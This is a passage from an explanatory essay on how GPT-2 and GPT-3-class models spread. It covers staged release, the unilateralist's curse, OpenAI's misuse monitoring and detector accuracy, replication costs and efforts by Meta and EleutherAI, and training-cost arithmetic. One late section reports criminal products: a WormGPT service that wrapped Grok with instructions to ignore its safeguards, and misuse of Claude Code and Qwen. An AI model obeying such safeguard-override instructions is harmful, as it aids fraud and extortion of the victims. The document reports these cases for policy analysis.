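If seven groups each have an independent 10% chance of releasing their model, the chance that at least one does is $1-0.9^7$, or about 52%. A release is slightly more likely than not, even though any given group will very probably withhold its model, as OpenAI would like. To reduce the chance of a release to 10%, OpenAI would have needed each group to be about 98.5% likely to withhold.

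Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this can go wrong even when everybody means well. In their model each of $N$ agents wants to take some step, such as publishing, only if its true value to the world, $V^*$, is positive. Nobody knows $V^*$. Each agent sees it with a random error added, and acts if the result is above zero. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the errors and $V^*$ is negative, the chance that at least one agent acts by mistake is

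$$P=1-F(-V^*)^N$$

Suppose the agents' errors in estimating the value of publishing are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is $V^*=-1$, so that publishing does moderate harm. A single agent will then wrongly judge publishing to be beneficial about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent makes this mistake is about 50% with four agents and 70% with seven. The most optimistic agent decides for all of them, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the value of the goods. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

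Having several independent holders is a curse only if publishing does more harm than good, meaning $V^*$ is negative. If publishing does more good than harm, having several holders is useful, because one of them will probably publish even if the others are too cautious. So to call the Brown release an example of the curse, we would have to know that it did net harm, and the students and OpenAI disagreed about that.

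Bostrom and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, pooling information, demanding stronger evidence before acting alone, and deferring to the group whatever one's private opinion. They sum up the last as "comply in action, defy in thought", which roughly fits AI21's behaviour. They admit, however, that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, since dissidents and whistleblowers have often been right. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to argue against them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may just remember the lone actors who turned out well. They add that a real bias towards acting alone could still have done good in the past if it offset an even stronger habit of deferring to authority.

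Both formulas assume that the groups decide separately, but in 2019 they did not. Leahy talked to OpenAI and to Shlegeris. Hugging Face and AI21 explicitly matched OpenAI's releases. In March, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed non-profit, brought researchers and managers together over dinner to discuss when to withhold research. If all seven groups had copied one group's decision, the chance of a release would have been 10% instead of 52%. The true figure for a partly coordinated field lies between the two, but no one has the data to estimate it.

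Grover's developers withheld their model partly because others were withholding theirs, and released it when others stopped waiting. Because developers' decisions were linked in this way, a single release could lead to more.

Who is left out of the conversation also matters. The GPT-2 researchers did not answer the Brown students' emails. The students might have published even if they had received a reply, but Leahy's case suggests that a phone call could have been worth trying. Salesforce discussed CTRL with the Partnership on AI but not with OpenAI's policy team. Solaiman and colleagues write that OpenAI was largely unable to find out how other groups' replication efforts were going.

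Shevlane thinks companies are better placed than universities to withhold a model, since their managers can block publication and their lawyers and press officers worry about the consequences of publishing. Nvidia fits that pattern, but Salesforce published a model slightly larger than GPT-2, arguing that openness would make its results reproducible and help researchers fight misuse.

### What OpenAI saw people doing

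While others decided whether to publish, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse. It sorted potential misusers into three tiers, from curious amateurs to state-sponsored groups, which leave very different traces. The lower two tiers often organise in public, so OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or coordinating harassment. It treated talk there as an early sign of what people might be building in private.

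Solaiman and colleagues report that OpenAI found some people discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing, and a few with explicit plans, but saw no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. Those who discussed misuse showed little understanding of machine learning, and the talk had died down by mid-May. OpenAI attributed most of the discussion to press coverage of its own announcement. By November it had concluded that the lower tiers of malicious actors were a less immediate threat than it had thought.

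The middle tier could use openly shared interfaces that programmers had built for running GPT-2 on Reddit and on the chat service Discord. But it was still hard to get the model to produce convincing messages reliably without a person checking them. OpenAI expected the danger to grow if somebody offered a simple service for producing text in bulk, and compared this to the DeepFakes app, which let people without special skills make fake videos.

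OpenAI could learn almost nothing about the top tier from monitoring forums, because a state agency would not discuss its plans there whether or not it was using GPT-2. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not devote significant resources to tracking such groups. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but the published report does not name them or describe what they used the models for.

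OpenAI also asked outsiders to test what a determined group could do with GPT-2. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism fine-tuned it on four sets of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. The resulting models picked up the vocabulary and positions of each ideology fairly quickly and could produce consistent propaganda. This showed that an extremist group with the weights and some skill could do the same, but not that any had tried.

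### Whether readers and software could tell

GPT-2's value to a propagandist would depend on whether readers believed its text. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University gave the model the opening of a real *New York Times* article and had it write the rest. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers found the machine-written articles credible, compared with 83% for genuine *Times* articles. But a person had picked out the better samples, as a propagandist presumably would.

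Kreps and McCain then repeated the test without the hand-picking, using a script to weed out obvious faults such as stray advertisements. They asked people to rate the articles' clarity, accuracy and believability, and combined the answers into a score out of 10. OpenAI published the results with the full model in November:

| Model | Credibility score | Public from |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 | May |
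| 774 million parameters | 6.72 | August |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 6.91 | November |

The 774M model thus accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement in credibility from the 355M model to the full one. OpenAI released it on 20 August, two days before the Brown students published. The full model, which OpenAI withheld for another eleven weeks, scored only 0.19 points higher. The gain was small partly because the larger models improved most in accuracy, which mattered less to readers than whether the story was plausible, and many who noticed an error explained it away.

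Software recognised GPT-2's text better than people did, but not reliably. In May, OpenAI published sample outputs from all four sizes of the model, together with a simple detector that counted words and word pairs. On a test where half the texts were machine-written, so guessing would score 50%, the detector was 88% accurate for the smallest model and 74% for the largest. When the generator was limited to the 40 likeliest next tokens, a common setting, its text became more predictable and accuracy rose to 97% and 93%. By November, OpenAI had a stronger detector that was about 95% accurate on the full model's text.

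OpenAI had estimated in August that a working detection system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. If 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written, a detector that is 95% accurate on both kinds of post will flag 95 machine posts but also 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote, so more than four out of five flags are wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag about 100 machine posts and 10 human ones. OpenAI therefore wanted to combine detection with human judgement and other evidence, such as how many accounts share an internet address.

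An adversary could also make detection harder by fine-tuning the model. The accuracy of one of OpenAI's simple detectors dropped to 76% after the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews. The Middlebury team found that a detector can miss most fine-tuned text and still be useful if it hardly ever flags human writing, because even one or two flagged posts in a hundred from the same network would be good grounds for suspicion.

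These experiments bear on the Brown students' claim that defenders needed open models. Solaiman and colleagues got their best detection results from RoBERTa, a Facebook model that doesn't generate text, trained on GPT-2's output. A GPT-2 model of equal capacity did worse. Detectors trained on a small model's text did poorly on a larger model's, so defenders needed samples from the large one, but OpenAI had been providing those since May without the weights. The students' argument is stronger for fine-tuned text, since outsiders need the weights to produce examples of what a fine-tuned model would write.

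### Two explanations for the quiet

In November, Solaiman and colleagues wrote for OpenAI that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid release strategy, since the smaller model was out and the method had been described. OpenAI did not present the lack of misuse as proof that withholding had worked. An OpenAI employee later acknowledged to Shevlane that the number of similar models already in circulation had contributed to the decision to release.

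If the delay had been holding misuse back, misuse should have increased when the delay ended. OpenAI saw little sign of this in the weeks after the Brown release, but that is a short test. Clark (2024) reviewed OpenAI's predictions five years later in *Import AI 375*. He found that every misuse on the February 2019 list had happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later. Even then, he judged the effects less serious than OpenAI had expected. In his view, the most disruptive use of language models so far was one OpenAI had not listed, the mass production of low-grade web content for money.

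This makes it more likely that GPT-2 was too weak to test the value of the delay. Clark is a credible source because he helped design the policy and concedes that it rested on a misjudgement. However, in 2024 he was also arguing against strict regulation of AI, and his account suits that argument. The forum monitoring still supports the same conclusion. The people who talked about misuse in 2019 could have downloaded the 355M model in May and the 774M model in August, and OpenAI found no sign that they did anything harmful with either.

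The delay arguably did some good by giving people time to prepare. They used the nine months to build detectors, study the credibility of GPT-2's output and draw up agreements for sharing models privately. This work probably does not explain the lack of reported misuse, since most of it was preparation for later models. OpenAI also considered its best detector too inaccurate to use alone, and released it on the same day as the full model.

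Clark says OpenAI expected trouble so soon because its staff had asked themselves what an evil OpenAI would do with the technology, but very few organisations, even intelligence agencies, resembled OpenAI. In his account, misuse at scale required products as simple as ChatGPT. Ease of use can't be the whole explanation, because a website called Talk to Transformer let anyone try the released GPT-2 models from May 2019. But the site only generated passages one at a time, and the text was often incoherent, so both the quality of the text and the convenience of the tools probably had to improve. Clark also regrets that OpenAI had run an experiment on fake news but none on impersonation, which left outsiders no way to judge how seriously to take its warning about impersonation.

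A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that withholding GPT-2 was partly symbolic. Besides preventing harm from the model itself, it was meant to change publication habits before models became dangerous enough for those habits to matter. There is some evidence that this worked. In early 2020 Google withheld the weights of a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot, citing safety and bias, and Microsoft did not share a 17-billion-parameter language model. The OpenAI employee attributed Microsoft's choice to the concerns GPT-2 had raised. But both companies also had commercial reasons to keep large models to themselves, and Shevlane could not get interviews with the people who built the two models.

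The policy may also have encouraged the copying it was meant to stay ahead of. Clark suspects that there would have been fewer replications if OpenAI had published GPT-2 immediately, because fewer people would have wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. Leahy's account of the model's mystique supports him, and so does the fact that the Grover and Brown teams built their own models after failing to get the access they wanted. But Google and Nvidia had hardware to sell and would have wanted to show off large models anyway. Immediate publication would have given everyone the original GPT-2 in February. But the effort to copy it produced public training code and a public dataset, which also helped people who wanted to train the next model.

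## Case studies of the models that followed GPT-3

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI described it in a paper on 28 May 2020 and soon offered hosted access. It published no weights, even for a smaller version, so people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 had no smaller working model to start from. Meta offered a replica to outside researchers about 23 months after the paper.

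Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier finished in December 2022, is the fullest account of those months. He examined nine models in detail, including GPT-3, and looked more briefly at every similar model he could find up to September 2022. A model counted as "GPT-3-like" if it predicted text token by token, used all its parameters on every token, and took at least $10^{23}$ FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train. GPT-3 took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$. Seven of the nine qualified.

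Training compute is a convenient way to compare models because outsiders can usually roughly estimate it, while developers report results on different benchmarks and in different languages. Parameter counts can mislead. PanGu-α, a Chinese model, has 207 billion parameters, but its developers used only about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute, and Cottier was 90% confident that it was clearly worse than GPT-3.

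Cottier spent about 500 hours on the project and consulted around 30 experts. He gave his figures 90% intervals, ranges that he thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value. Where he had no systematic way to set a range, he asked himself what he would be willing to bet on. The intervals are wide, typically running from half to double the central estimate for compute, 0.4 to 2.7 times for cost, and plus or minus 50% for team size.

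### Who had an equivalent, and when

| Time after GPT-3's paper | Event | Who had the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | DeepMind, Google's sister company, finishes training Gopher, a better model | DeepMind |
| 12 months | Naver, a South Korean internet company, announces HyperCLOVA, perhaps as good in Korean | Naver |
| 23 months | Meta releases OPT-175B, a copy of GPT-3 | Researchers approved by Meta |
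| 26 months | BigScience, an open research collaboration, releases BLOOM, a model of similar size | Anyone |

The seven-month gap between GPT-3 and Gopher measures how quickly one of the world's best-funded laboratories caught up. DeepMind did not publish a paper on Gopher until December 2021 and kept the weights, so the model was of no use to anyone outside the company. The gap is also longer if measured from the end of GPT-3's training, which Cottier guessed was around October 2019. That would put DeepMind 14 months behind.

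Most people waited much longer. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model from the first two years came from an AI company with more than $10 million in capital, or from such a company working with universities or a state. He found none built solely by academics, hobbyists, very small companies or government laboratories. Intelligence agencies may have trained models in secret, but he did not try to estimate how likely that was.

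Cottier distinguishes replication from incremental research as ways for a second developer to produce a model like GPT-3. Replication means training a new model with the same architecture and getting within 2% of the original's performance on the same benchmarks. Incremental research means making a fairly small change to a known method and getting comparable or better results. Gopher had 280 billion parameters. Jurassic-1-Jumbo, from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, had a larger token vocabulary than GPT-3, and several Asian companies trained models mainly on Chinese or Korean.

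Incremental research produced nine GPT-3-like models before OPT-175B, the first successful replication by Cottier's definition. This fits the incentives. A company that can afford to copy GPT-3 can usually afford to improve on it, and a better model, or one for a new language, makes a better product and a more publishable paper. For the same reason, these companies had little wish to give the results away, and none of the nine models had its weights made widely available. The capability spread from one large developer to several others, but a would-be misuser without a laboratory gained at most the chance to apply for hosted access to another company's model.

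OPT-175B widened access to model weights. Cottier estimated that about 1,000 people (interval 200 to 3,000) were eligible to download its weights. By comparison, across all the models he studied, the core teams whose size he could estimate had 73 members in total.

### Meta's copy

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes Meta's attempt to roughly match GPT-3 in size and performance so that outsiders could study a model of this kind. Meta published eight smaller models, with up to 66 billion parameters, and let researchers at universities, public bodies, civil society groups and industrial laboratories apply for access to the largest.

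The team took most of its settings from the GPT-3 paper, partly to reduce the risk of unstable training. OpenAI had published GPT-3's learning rates, whereas Leahy had to guess GPT-2's in 2019. Meta trained the model on 992 Nvidia A100 chips for about two months, during which hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 machines. The model's error still shot up at times, and the engineers then resumed training from an earlier saved copy with a lower learning rate. They also tried a simpler optimiser, but progress stalled and they switched back. Zhang and colleagues published their full logbook, which gives later teams some of the practical knowledge that papers usually leave out.

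| Cottier's estimate | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final training run | $12 million (5–33 million) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3 million) |
| Total compute cost, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million (15–130 million) | $6 million (4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from start of project to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

Faster chips and more efficient use of them account for most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run. OpenAI used Nvidia's older V100 chip, which has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second. Meta used the A100, which rented for about the same price and has a peak speed of 312 trillion. Meta also ran its chips at about 47% of peak speed, compared with a reported 21% for GPT-3. Together, these differences gave Meta about 5.6 times as much useful arithmetic per chip.

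The total costs are much less certain. Cottier assumed that any such project uses about three times as much compute as its final run (interval 2 to 5), based on his own intuition and one expert's opinion, and then combined the ranges. Because he made the same assumption for both models, we can't use the totals to judge whether Meta needed fewer experiments than OpenAI. Meta presumably did need fewer, since it knew from the start that a model of this design would work.

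It is doubtful whether OPT-175B equalled GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on 16 standard language tests and found similar results on ten. On average, OPT-175B scored about as well as GPT-3 when the prompt contained no worked examples and somewhat lower when it contained some. They could not reproduce GPT-3's published score on one test even when they ran GPT-3 itself on OpenAI's servers, so part of the gap may come from how the two companies ran the tests.

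Cottier calculated that OPT-175B was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average over 14 tests, which only just met his threshold for a replication. He had chosen that threshold partly because Meta called its model "comparable" to GPT-3, so it relied in part on the claim it was meant to check. After he published, readers told him that people who used both models found OPT-175B much worse in practice. In January 2023 he added a note accepting that OPT-175B and BLOOM were both very likely significantly less capable than GPT-3 overall. He told one reader that if he were starting again, he would probably not count OPT-175B as a successful replication.

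The 23 months are therefore better read as a minimum. As of 15 November 2022, nearly 30 months after the GPT-3 paper, Cottier was 90% confident that nobody could freely download a model that was uncontroversially better than GPT-3. The closest candidate, GLM-130B from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was probably better, but people had to apply for its weights.

### What held developers back

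Compute was the biggest obstacle in Cottier's cases. Every developer that succeeded had between $1 million and $10 million to spend on it. For an average project, he estimated that compute cost 16 times as much as salaries (interval 3 to 81) and about 31 times as much as collecting the raw training text (interval 7 to 97).

Cottier ranked machine-learning and engineering expertise second. The salary comparison understates its importance because it leaves out the difficulty of finding and hiring the few people who had trained models of this size. A researcher at an AI safety laboratory told him that universities had particular trouble getting this expertise, since doctoral students don't learn how to spread a training run over hundreds of chips, and the skill does little for an academic career.

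Developers also slowed one another down by publishing late. Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier, and DeepMind the Gopher paper nine months earlier. Both seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to powerful models. A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the company had held GPT-3 back for months, "white-knuckling it" in case a rival published first. Unlike withholding weights, publishing late delays the news that the method works.

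That news mattered a good deal to Google and DeepMind, which already had the chips, engineers and data. In Cottier's view, they lacked only the conviction that simply making a language model bigger would be so useful. DeepMind was already inclined to believe this and surpassed GPT-3 in seven months. Google, which had been paying less attention, took about 18 months to surpass it with PaLM.

### What sped them up

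Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the most important accelerator, ahead of donated computing and open software. OpenAI had tried to avoid publicity by releasing the paper without its usual blog post and including a discussion of the model's weaknesses. For six weeks hardly anyone noticed, and Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their later peak.

Searches for GPT-3 rose sharply in mid-July 2020, after people with hosted access began posting what they had made with the model. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets from 12 to 22 July that mentioned GPT-3. The number of tweets rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours, and the most popular ones showed GPT-3 writing working software. Hosted access let OpenAI control how people used the model, but it also let customers show the public, far more vividly than the GPT-3 paper had, that the model was worth copying.

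How much time this saved other developers is hard to say. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 brought forward the work of DeepMind and Google by six months (interval 1 to 18). He started from an estimate that GPT-3 had arrived 11 months earlier than experts would have expected, which is a weighted average of three rough methods:

- The average growth of training compute before 2020 pointed to a model of GPT-3's size about 25 months later than the real one (weight 30%).
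- The same trend, with an allowance for the most expensive models running well ahead of it, pointed to a delay of only two months (weight 50%).
- A researcher who had trained large models thought GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early (weight 20%).

The weighted sum does come to about 11 months, but the inputs range from two months to 25, and the result depends heavily on how much one trusts each. Cottier then lowered the figure because interest in large language models was already growing. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told him that the company had begun scaling up its language models soon after October 2019 and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising. Cottier could not separate the effects of the paper, the July publicity, and any inside knowledge that may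 have reached rivals earlier.

Open software helped smaller developers more. Megatron-LM, the training code that Nvidia published in 2019, grew into a general tool for splitting a large model across many chips, and Meta, AI21 Labs, BigScience and the volunteer group EleutherAI all used it. Cottier calls this a "diffusion cascade", in which datasets, tools and small models spread first and make the large model easier to build, even if its developer releases nothing more. A cascade can last for years. To build OPT-175B, Meta's engineers used Nvidia's code, some of EleutherAI's training text, and the tokenizer that OpenAI had released with the smallest GPT-2 in February 2019.

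Cottier also estimated that publishing all the settings of a GPT-3-like model saved a replicator about 8% of the compute (interval 1% to 20%). He estimated that the lack of ready-made training code delayed EleutherAI by two months and Meta by only two weeks. If that is roughly right, withholding code mainly delays groups with few engineers.

### EleutherAI and the 20-billion-parameter model

EleutherAI was the only other group that Cottier found openly trying to replicate GPT-3. Connor Leahy, who had withheld his copy of GPT-2 the year before, founded it in July 2020 with Sid Black and Leo Gao, according to its website. It had no office or payroll, only a Discord chat server that anyone could join. VentureBeat reported that it began as "something of a joke", but that the founders soon hoped to deliver the code and weights of a GPT-3-like model by the following August.

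EleutherAI released a series of smaller models instead. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) list them in order in *EleutherAI*. Each was the largest publicly available English model of its type when it came out, not counting an 11-billion-parameter model that performed very poorly.

| Model | Parameters | Released |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion | 2021 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 2021 |
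| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | February 2022 |

The group also published the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of training text. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) presented the last and largest of the models, which had about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters. The model took about a sixth as much compute to train as GPT-3 and performed significantly worse.

EleutherAI had planned to train a larger model than GPT-NeoX-20B. It had outgrown the free chips of Google's lending programme when CoreWeave, a young cloud computing company, offered it free use of enough chips to train a model on GPT-3's scale. In return, EleutherAI agreed to thank the company "very loudly", distil the finished model into a cheaper one, and publish the weights. But a worldwide chip shortage delayed the hardware for months, and CoreWeave's own budget was limited. Black, who did more of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B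 than anyone else, told Cottier that the team would probably have replicated GPT-3 with more chips.

Black later put the chance that the team had the necessary skill at 40–50%. Cottier thought this was overconfident, because a model nine times larger would have caused problems the team had never faced, but he still put the chance above 20%. Relying on volunteers was another weakness. Phang and colleagues write that members often lost interest in a project after an enthusiastic start, or delivered their share late or not at all.

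There is also some evidence that EleutherAI chose not to train a larger model. The team decided to end the training run in late January 2022, after 400 billion tokens, according to EleutherAI. That is 20 tokens for each parameter, where GPT-3 had fewer than two. A few months later DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on, and that a ratio close to EleutherAI's made better use of the same compute. In hindsight a larger model might have been a poor use of compute, but EleutherAI says it hit on this ratio by accident, so a lack of chips better explains why it initially settled on 20 billion parameters. Once Meta and BigScience had released models of GPT-3's size, the group also had less reason to train another, and some of its members had contributed to BLOOM.

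EleutherAI's difficulties are in tension with its argument for publishing. In a post explaining the policy, EleutherAI wrote that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI's paper appeared, because the paper showed how simple such a model was to build. It argued that if volunteers with donated computing could build one, "then just about anyone can". The volunteers did not succeed, and the organisations that did had millions of dollars to spend.

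The post's better argument is that a tiny minority of the most dangerous actors probably causes nearly all the harm, and that these actors have enough money to build their own models. This may be true of state propaganda, but it leaves out ordinary criminals, who depend on somebody else to publish a model. The group also argued that safety researchers without much money needed real weights to work on, an argument that does not depend on how easy replication is. It said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, since nobody could know what such a system might do.

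### Criminal use of GPT-J

The best-known criminal product linked to an EleutherAI model is WormGPT, a chatbot that its seller advertised on a hacking forum as free of ChatGPT's restrictions. In July 2023, the email security company SlashNext reported that WormGPT appeared to be based on GPT-J, with extra training on material about malware. When SlashNext asked it for an email pressing an account manager to pay a fraudulent invoice, it produced a persuasive one. The seller did not disclose the training data, and the link to GPT-J seems to rest largely on the seller's description.

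WormGPT's customers didn't need the weights because they paid a subscription and the seller ran the model for them. Cottier estimates that producing 150 million words in a day would cost about $240 in computing with a downloaded copy of BLOOM, compared with $4,000 through OpenAI's servers. But setting up the downloaded model would take an excellent computer science graduate with some training in language models about three months. Such a seller would therefore probably find customers, since one skilled person can do that work once and sell the result to thousands of people who couldn't do it themselves. OpenAI had worried about such services in 2019.

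WormGPT came to light two years after the release of GPT-J but less than eight months after ChatGPT made chatbots famous, so publicity about what the technology could do may have mattered as much to criminals as to rival laboratories.

Later cases involve both hosted and open-weight models. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks described two newer services sold under the WormGPT name. One sent its customers' requests to Grok, xAI's hosted model, with instructions to ignore its safeguards. The other was built on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. That August, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its hosted programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November 2025 Google described malware, used by Russian state hackers, that used the Chinese open-weight model Qwen to generate its commands. The malware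 accessed Qwen through Hugging Face's servers, so the attackers did not need to run the model themselves.

Published cases will overstate how often offenders use hosted models, because Anthropic can read the logs of its own service but nobody keeps logs of what people do with a model on their own machines. The cases therefore do not establish which kind of model offenders use more. They do show that some capable offenders choose a hosted model despite the risk of being caught, presumably because it is better or more convenient. Withholding weights does not hinder these offenders unless the developer also monitors and restricts hosted access.

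### Why GPT-3 took longer than GPT-2

The Brown students published their copy of GPT-2 189 days after OpenAI announced the model. A model roughly equal to GPT-3 took more than three times as long to become available, even to approved researchers. Cottier says this was mainly because GPT-3 needed about a hundred times as much training compute or more, and because OpenAI released no smaller versions of it. The original GPT-2 training run cost about $43,000, and the GPT-3 run cost about $12 million. Google's lending programme could give students enough free compute for GPT-2, but its free chips were not enough for EleutherAI to attempt a run the size of GPT-3's.

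Hosted access may also have contributed. The teams that built their own models because they lacked access to GPT-2 had no such option, whereas people curious about GPT-3 could apply to use it. This would have reduced demand for copies while the demonstrations on Twitter increased it, and nobody has measured which effect was larger.

GPT-3 may also have been unusually hard to copy. One reader pointed out to Cottier that small developers had caught up much faster with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. Cottier replied that Stable Diffusion, a rival image model with public weights, had needed about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute and used chips up to six times as efficient, which would make it roughly 36 times cheaper to train. If so, the delay depends mainly on how much the training run costs at the time, and a developer that withholds a cheap model should expect to gain much less than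 OpenAI did by withholding GPT-3.

Cottier was cautious about generalising from his results because he had studied only a small number of models, all of one type and all measured against GPT-3. Many of his broader conclusions rested more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence. He guessed that if his cases did not generalise at all, the probabilities he had assigned to his general claims would shift by 20 percentage points on average.

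## Measurements of the cost and skill a replication needs

How long a would-be replicator has to wait depends largely on what the training run costs, which a short formula can estimate. For a network like GPT-2 with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens of training text, the training compute is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per weight for each token. Predicting the token takes two, because the program multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total. Working out how to change the weight takes about four more.

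To get the price, divide the compute by the speed the chips actually achieve and multiply by the rent:

$$\text{cost}=\frac{C}{s\,u}\times\frac{p}{3600}$$

Here $s$ is a chip's peak speed in operations per second, $u$ is its utilisation (the share of that speed spent on useful work), and $p$ is its hourly price. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. The number of chips doesn't appear because ten chips finish in a tenth of the time for the same total rent, as long as adding chips doesn't lower utilisation.

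Nvidia's H100, a chip many developers have used since 2023, has a peak speed of about $10^{15}$ operations a second. The table below uses a price of $2.50 an hour and a utilisation of 40%.

| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | A run of $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.56 billion | 175 billion | – |
| Tokens | 30 billion (assumed) | 300 billion | – |
| Training compute | $2.8\times10^{20}$ | $3.15\times10^{23}$ | $5\times10^{26}$ |
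| H100-hours | 195 | 219,000 | 347 million |
| Cost | about $500 | about $550,000 | nearly $900 million |

The last column uses the research group Epoch AI's estimate of the size of the training run for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. All three costs are illustrative, and a different rental price or utilisation would change them proportionally. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million in 2020, so the same amount of computation has become roughly 20 times cheaper.

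The formula gives the price of one run that works the first time. It leaves out staff, data collection, post-training, and the failed runs and preliminary experiments that Cottier assumed would triple the compute cost. It also assumes that the chips are available to rent. Training GPT-3 on a single H100 would take 25 years, and the largest run in the table would take nearly five months on 100,000 of them.

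### What people have actually paid

Andrej Karpathy has repeatedly trained models comparable to GPT-2 and published what he spent. In May 2024 he trained the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for about $20 on eight A100s, the chip before the H100. He trained it on 10 billion tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes the software, llm.c, as about 4,000 lines of code.

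Later that year Karpathy trained the full-size model in 24 hours on eight H100s, which cost $28 an hour in total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. That is 192 chip-hours, and the formula gives 195. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the table's 30 billion tokens is close to the amount he used.

His newer project, nanochat, is a fairer check of the formula. According to its documentation, the January 2026 baseline run used $4.33\times10^{19}$ operations and took 10,949 seconds on eight H100s, or about 49% utilisation. The run cost $73 at $24 an hour, and the formula gives $75 with the table's price and utilisation. Karpathy's chips cost more per hour than the table's price, but they also did more work per hour.

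| Run | Standard reached | Time and hardware | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | Full GPT-2 | 7 days, 32 TPU v3s | $43,000 |
| llm.c, May 2024 | Smallest GPT-2 | 90 minutes, 8 A100s | $20 |
| llm.c, later in 2024 | Full GPT-2 | 24 hours, 8 H100s | $672 |
| nanochat, first release | Slightly better than full GPT-2 | 12 hours, 8 H100s | $290 |
| nanochat, January 2026 | Slightly better than full GPT-2 | 3.04 hours, 8 H100s | $73 |
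| nanochat, March 2026 | Full GPT-2 or better | 1.65 hours, 8 H100s | $40 |
| NanoGPT speedrun, June 2026 | Smallest GPT-2 | 77 seconds, 8 H100s | $0.50 |

The March record comes from RepoPilot, a site that summarises code repositories, and the cost assumes the same $24 an hour. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy (2026) explains that a nanochat model has to beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests. The model's architecture, tokenizer and training text all differ from GPT-2's, so it is a substitute for GPT-2 rather than a replica.

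The last row is from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition that began in May 2024. Contestants train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 on eight H100s until its loss on a fixed sample of FineWeb falls to 3.28, a perplexity of about 27. The first entry took 45 minutes. Wang (2026) reported in June that an automated system from the company Recursive had cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.34.

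Speedrun entries overstate progress a little, because contestants tune their programs to a single target. Keller Jordan, who started the competition, has acknowledged that some of the tricks probably won't work on larger models. Even so, the cost of matching the full GPT-2 fell about 600-fold between 2019 and January 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

### Where the savings came from

Hans Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, splits the fall in cost to $672 into three factors. He estimates that hardware became about 10 times cheaper per operation and that Karpathy needed about a third as many operations as OpenAI. He attributes the remaining factor of roughly 2.25 to better utilisation.

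His hardware figure is probably too high. It relies on Nvidia's headline speed for the H100, nearly $2\times10^{15}$ operations a second, which the chip reaches only when it can skip half the numbers in its calculations because they are zero. Ordinary training runs at half that speed at best. Correcting for this shifts some of the saving from hardware to utilisation:

| Source of the saving, 2019 to 2024 | Gundlach's estimate | With a peak of $10^{15}$ |
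|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 10 times | 5.4 times |
| Fewer operations | 3 times | 3.3 times |
| Better utilisation | 2.25 times | 3.5 times |

The factors in each column multiply to roughly the observed total. The split depends on how much text OpenAI used, which it never published. Karpathy estimates 100 billion tokens, or about ten passes through WebText. He used fewer than 30 billion from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. Gundlach thinks OpenAI could have made much of this saving itself by collecting more text instead of repeating what it had. He also warns that the prices and the number of passes could easily be wrong by a factor of four.

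The further drop from $672 to $73 is easier to explain, since both runs used H100s. The January run needed 6.5 times fewer operations, while utilisation and the rental price each improved by only about a fifth. Better algorithms and data therefore account for most of the saving since 2024.

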